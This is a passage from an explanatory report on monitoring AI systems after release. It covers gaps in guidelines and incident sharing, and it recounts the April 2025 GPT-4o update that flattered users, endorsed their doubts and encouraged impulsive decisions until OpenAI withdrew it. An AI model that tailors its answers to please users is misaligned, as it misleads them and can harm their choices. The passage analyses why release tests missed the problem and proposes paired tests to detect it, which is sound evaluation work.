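The categories come from a review of 87 papers and three workshops in 2025, with 33, 26 and 157 attendees. Two reviewers sorted the workshop comments by theme. The results are good evidence of what practitioners worry about, but not of how often systems fail or which failures do the most harm.

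The most basic gap is a lack of trusted guidelines and methods. Participants often didn't know what to measure, what baseline to compare it with, or how large a change should trigger action. Information also doesn't reach those who need it, including a model's developer and its customers. Each AI incident database uses its own criteria, so the association would find it hard to learn from a gas leak incident at another landlord.

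The longest list of problems concerned human factors, which made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature. Rao and colleagues think this could mean researchers have neglected the subject. Participants wanted to know who uses a system, what they intend and how using it changes their behaviour. Asking users is hard because pop-up surveys tend to get replies only from people who are unhappy. Reading conversations reveals more but also exposes private details, such as a tenant's illness.

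The report records these problems but offers no procedures for solving them, and it doesn't settle who should monitor, how often, or who must fix the problems that monitoring finds. These questions were still unsettled in November 2026. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which summarises a meeting of more than 400 people that May, lists evidence collection, the sharing of incident information and the division of responsibilities as future work.

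### A ChatGPT update that users liked

Rao and colleagues list sycophancy, in which a model's answers match what the user believes instead of what is true, among the problems that have surfaced after release. A well-known case began on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model that then powered ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. Complaints spread within days, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

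The update had gone through several of the stages described above. In an account published that May, OpenAI said its offline tests had looked good and the small share of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the positive results. None of its release tests measured sycophancy. The update also added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI believed had weakened the influence of another signal that limited sycophancy.

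The trial with a small share of users failed because it measured approval, which flattery tends to raise. Ten times as many users would have given OpenAI a more precise estimate of approval without correcting this flaw.

A metamorphic test could probably have found the sycophancy in OpenAI's update before release. The tester asks a model to assess the same business plan twice, once as a user who calls the plan brilliant and once as a user who doubts it. The assessment should stay the same. If the old version changed its verdict in 50 of 500 such pairs and the update in 125, the difference would be far too large to blame on chance. Researchers had already described sycophancy in language models, so testers had reason to look for it, and OpenAI said afterwards that it would add such tests to its release process. These pairs would reveal much less about whether a user comes to depend on the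 model's praise over several weeks.
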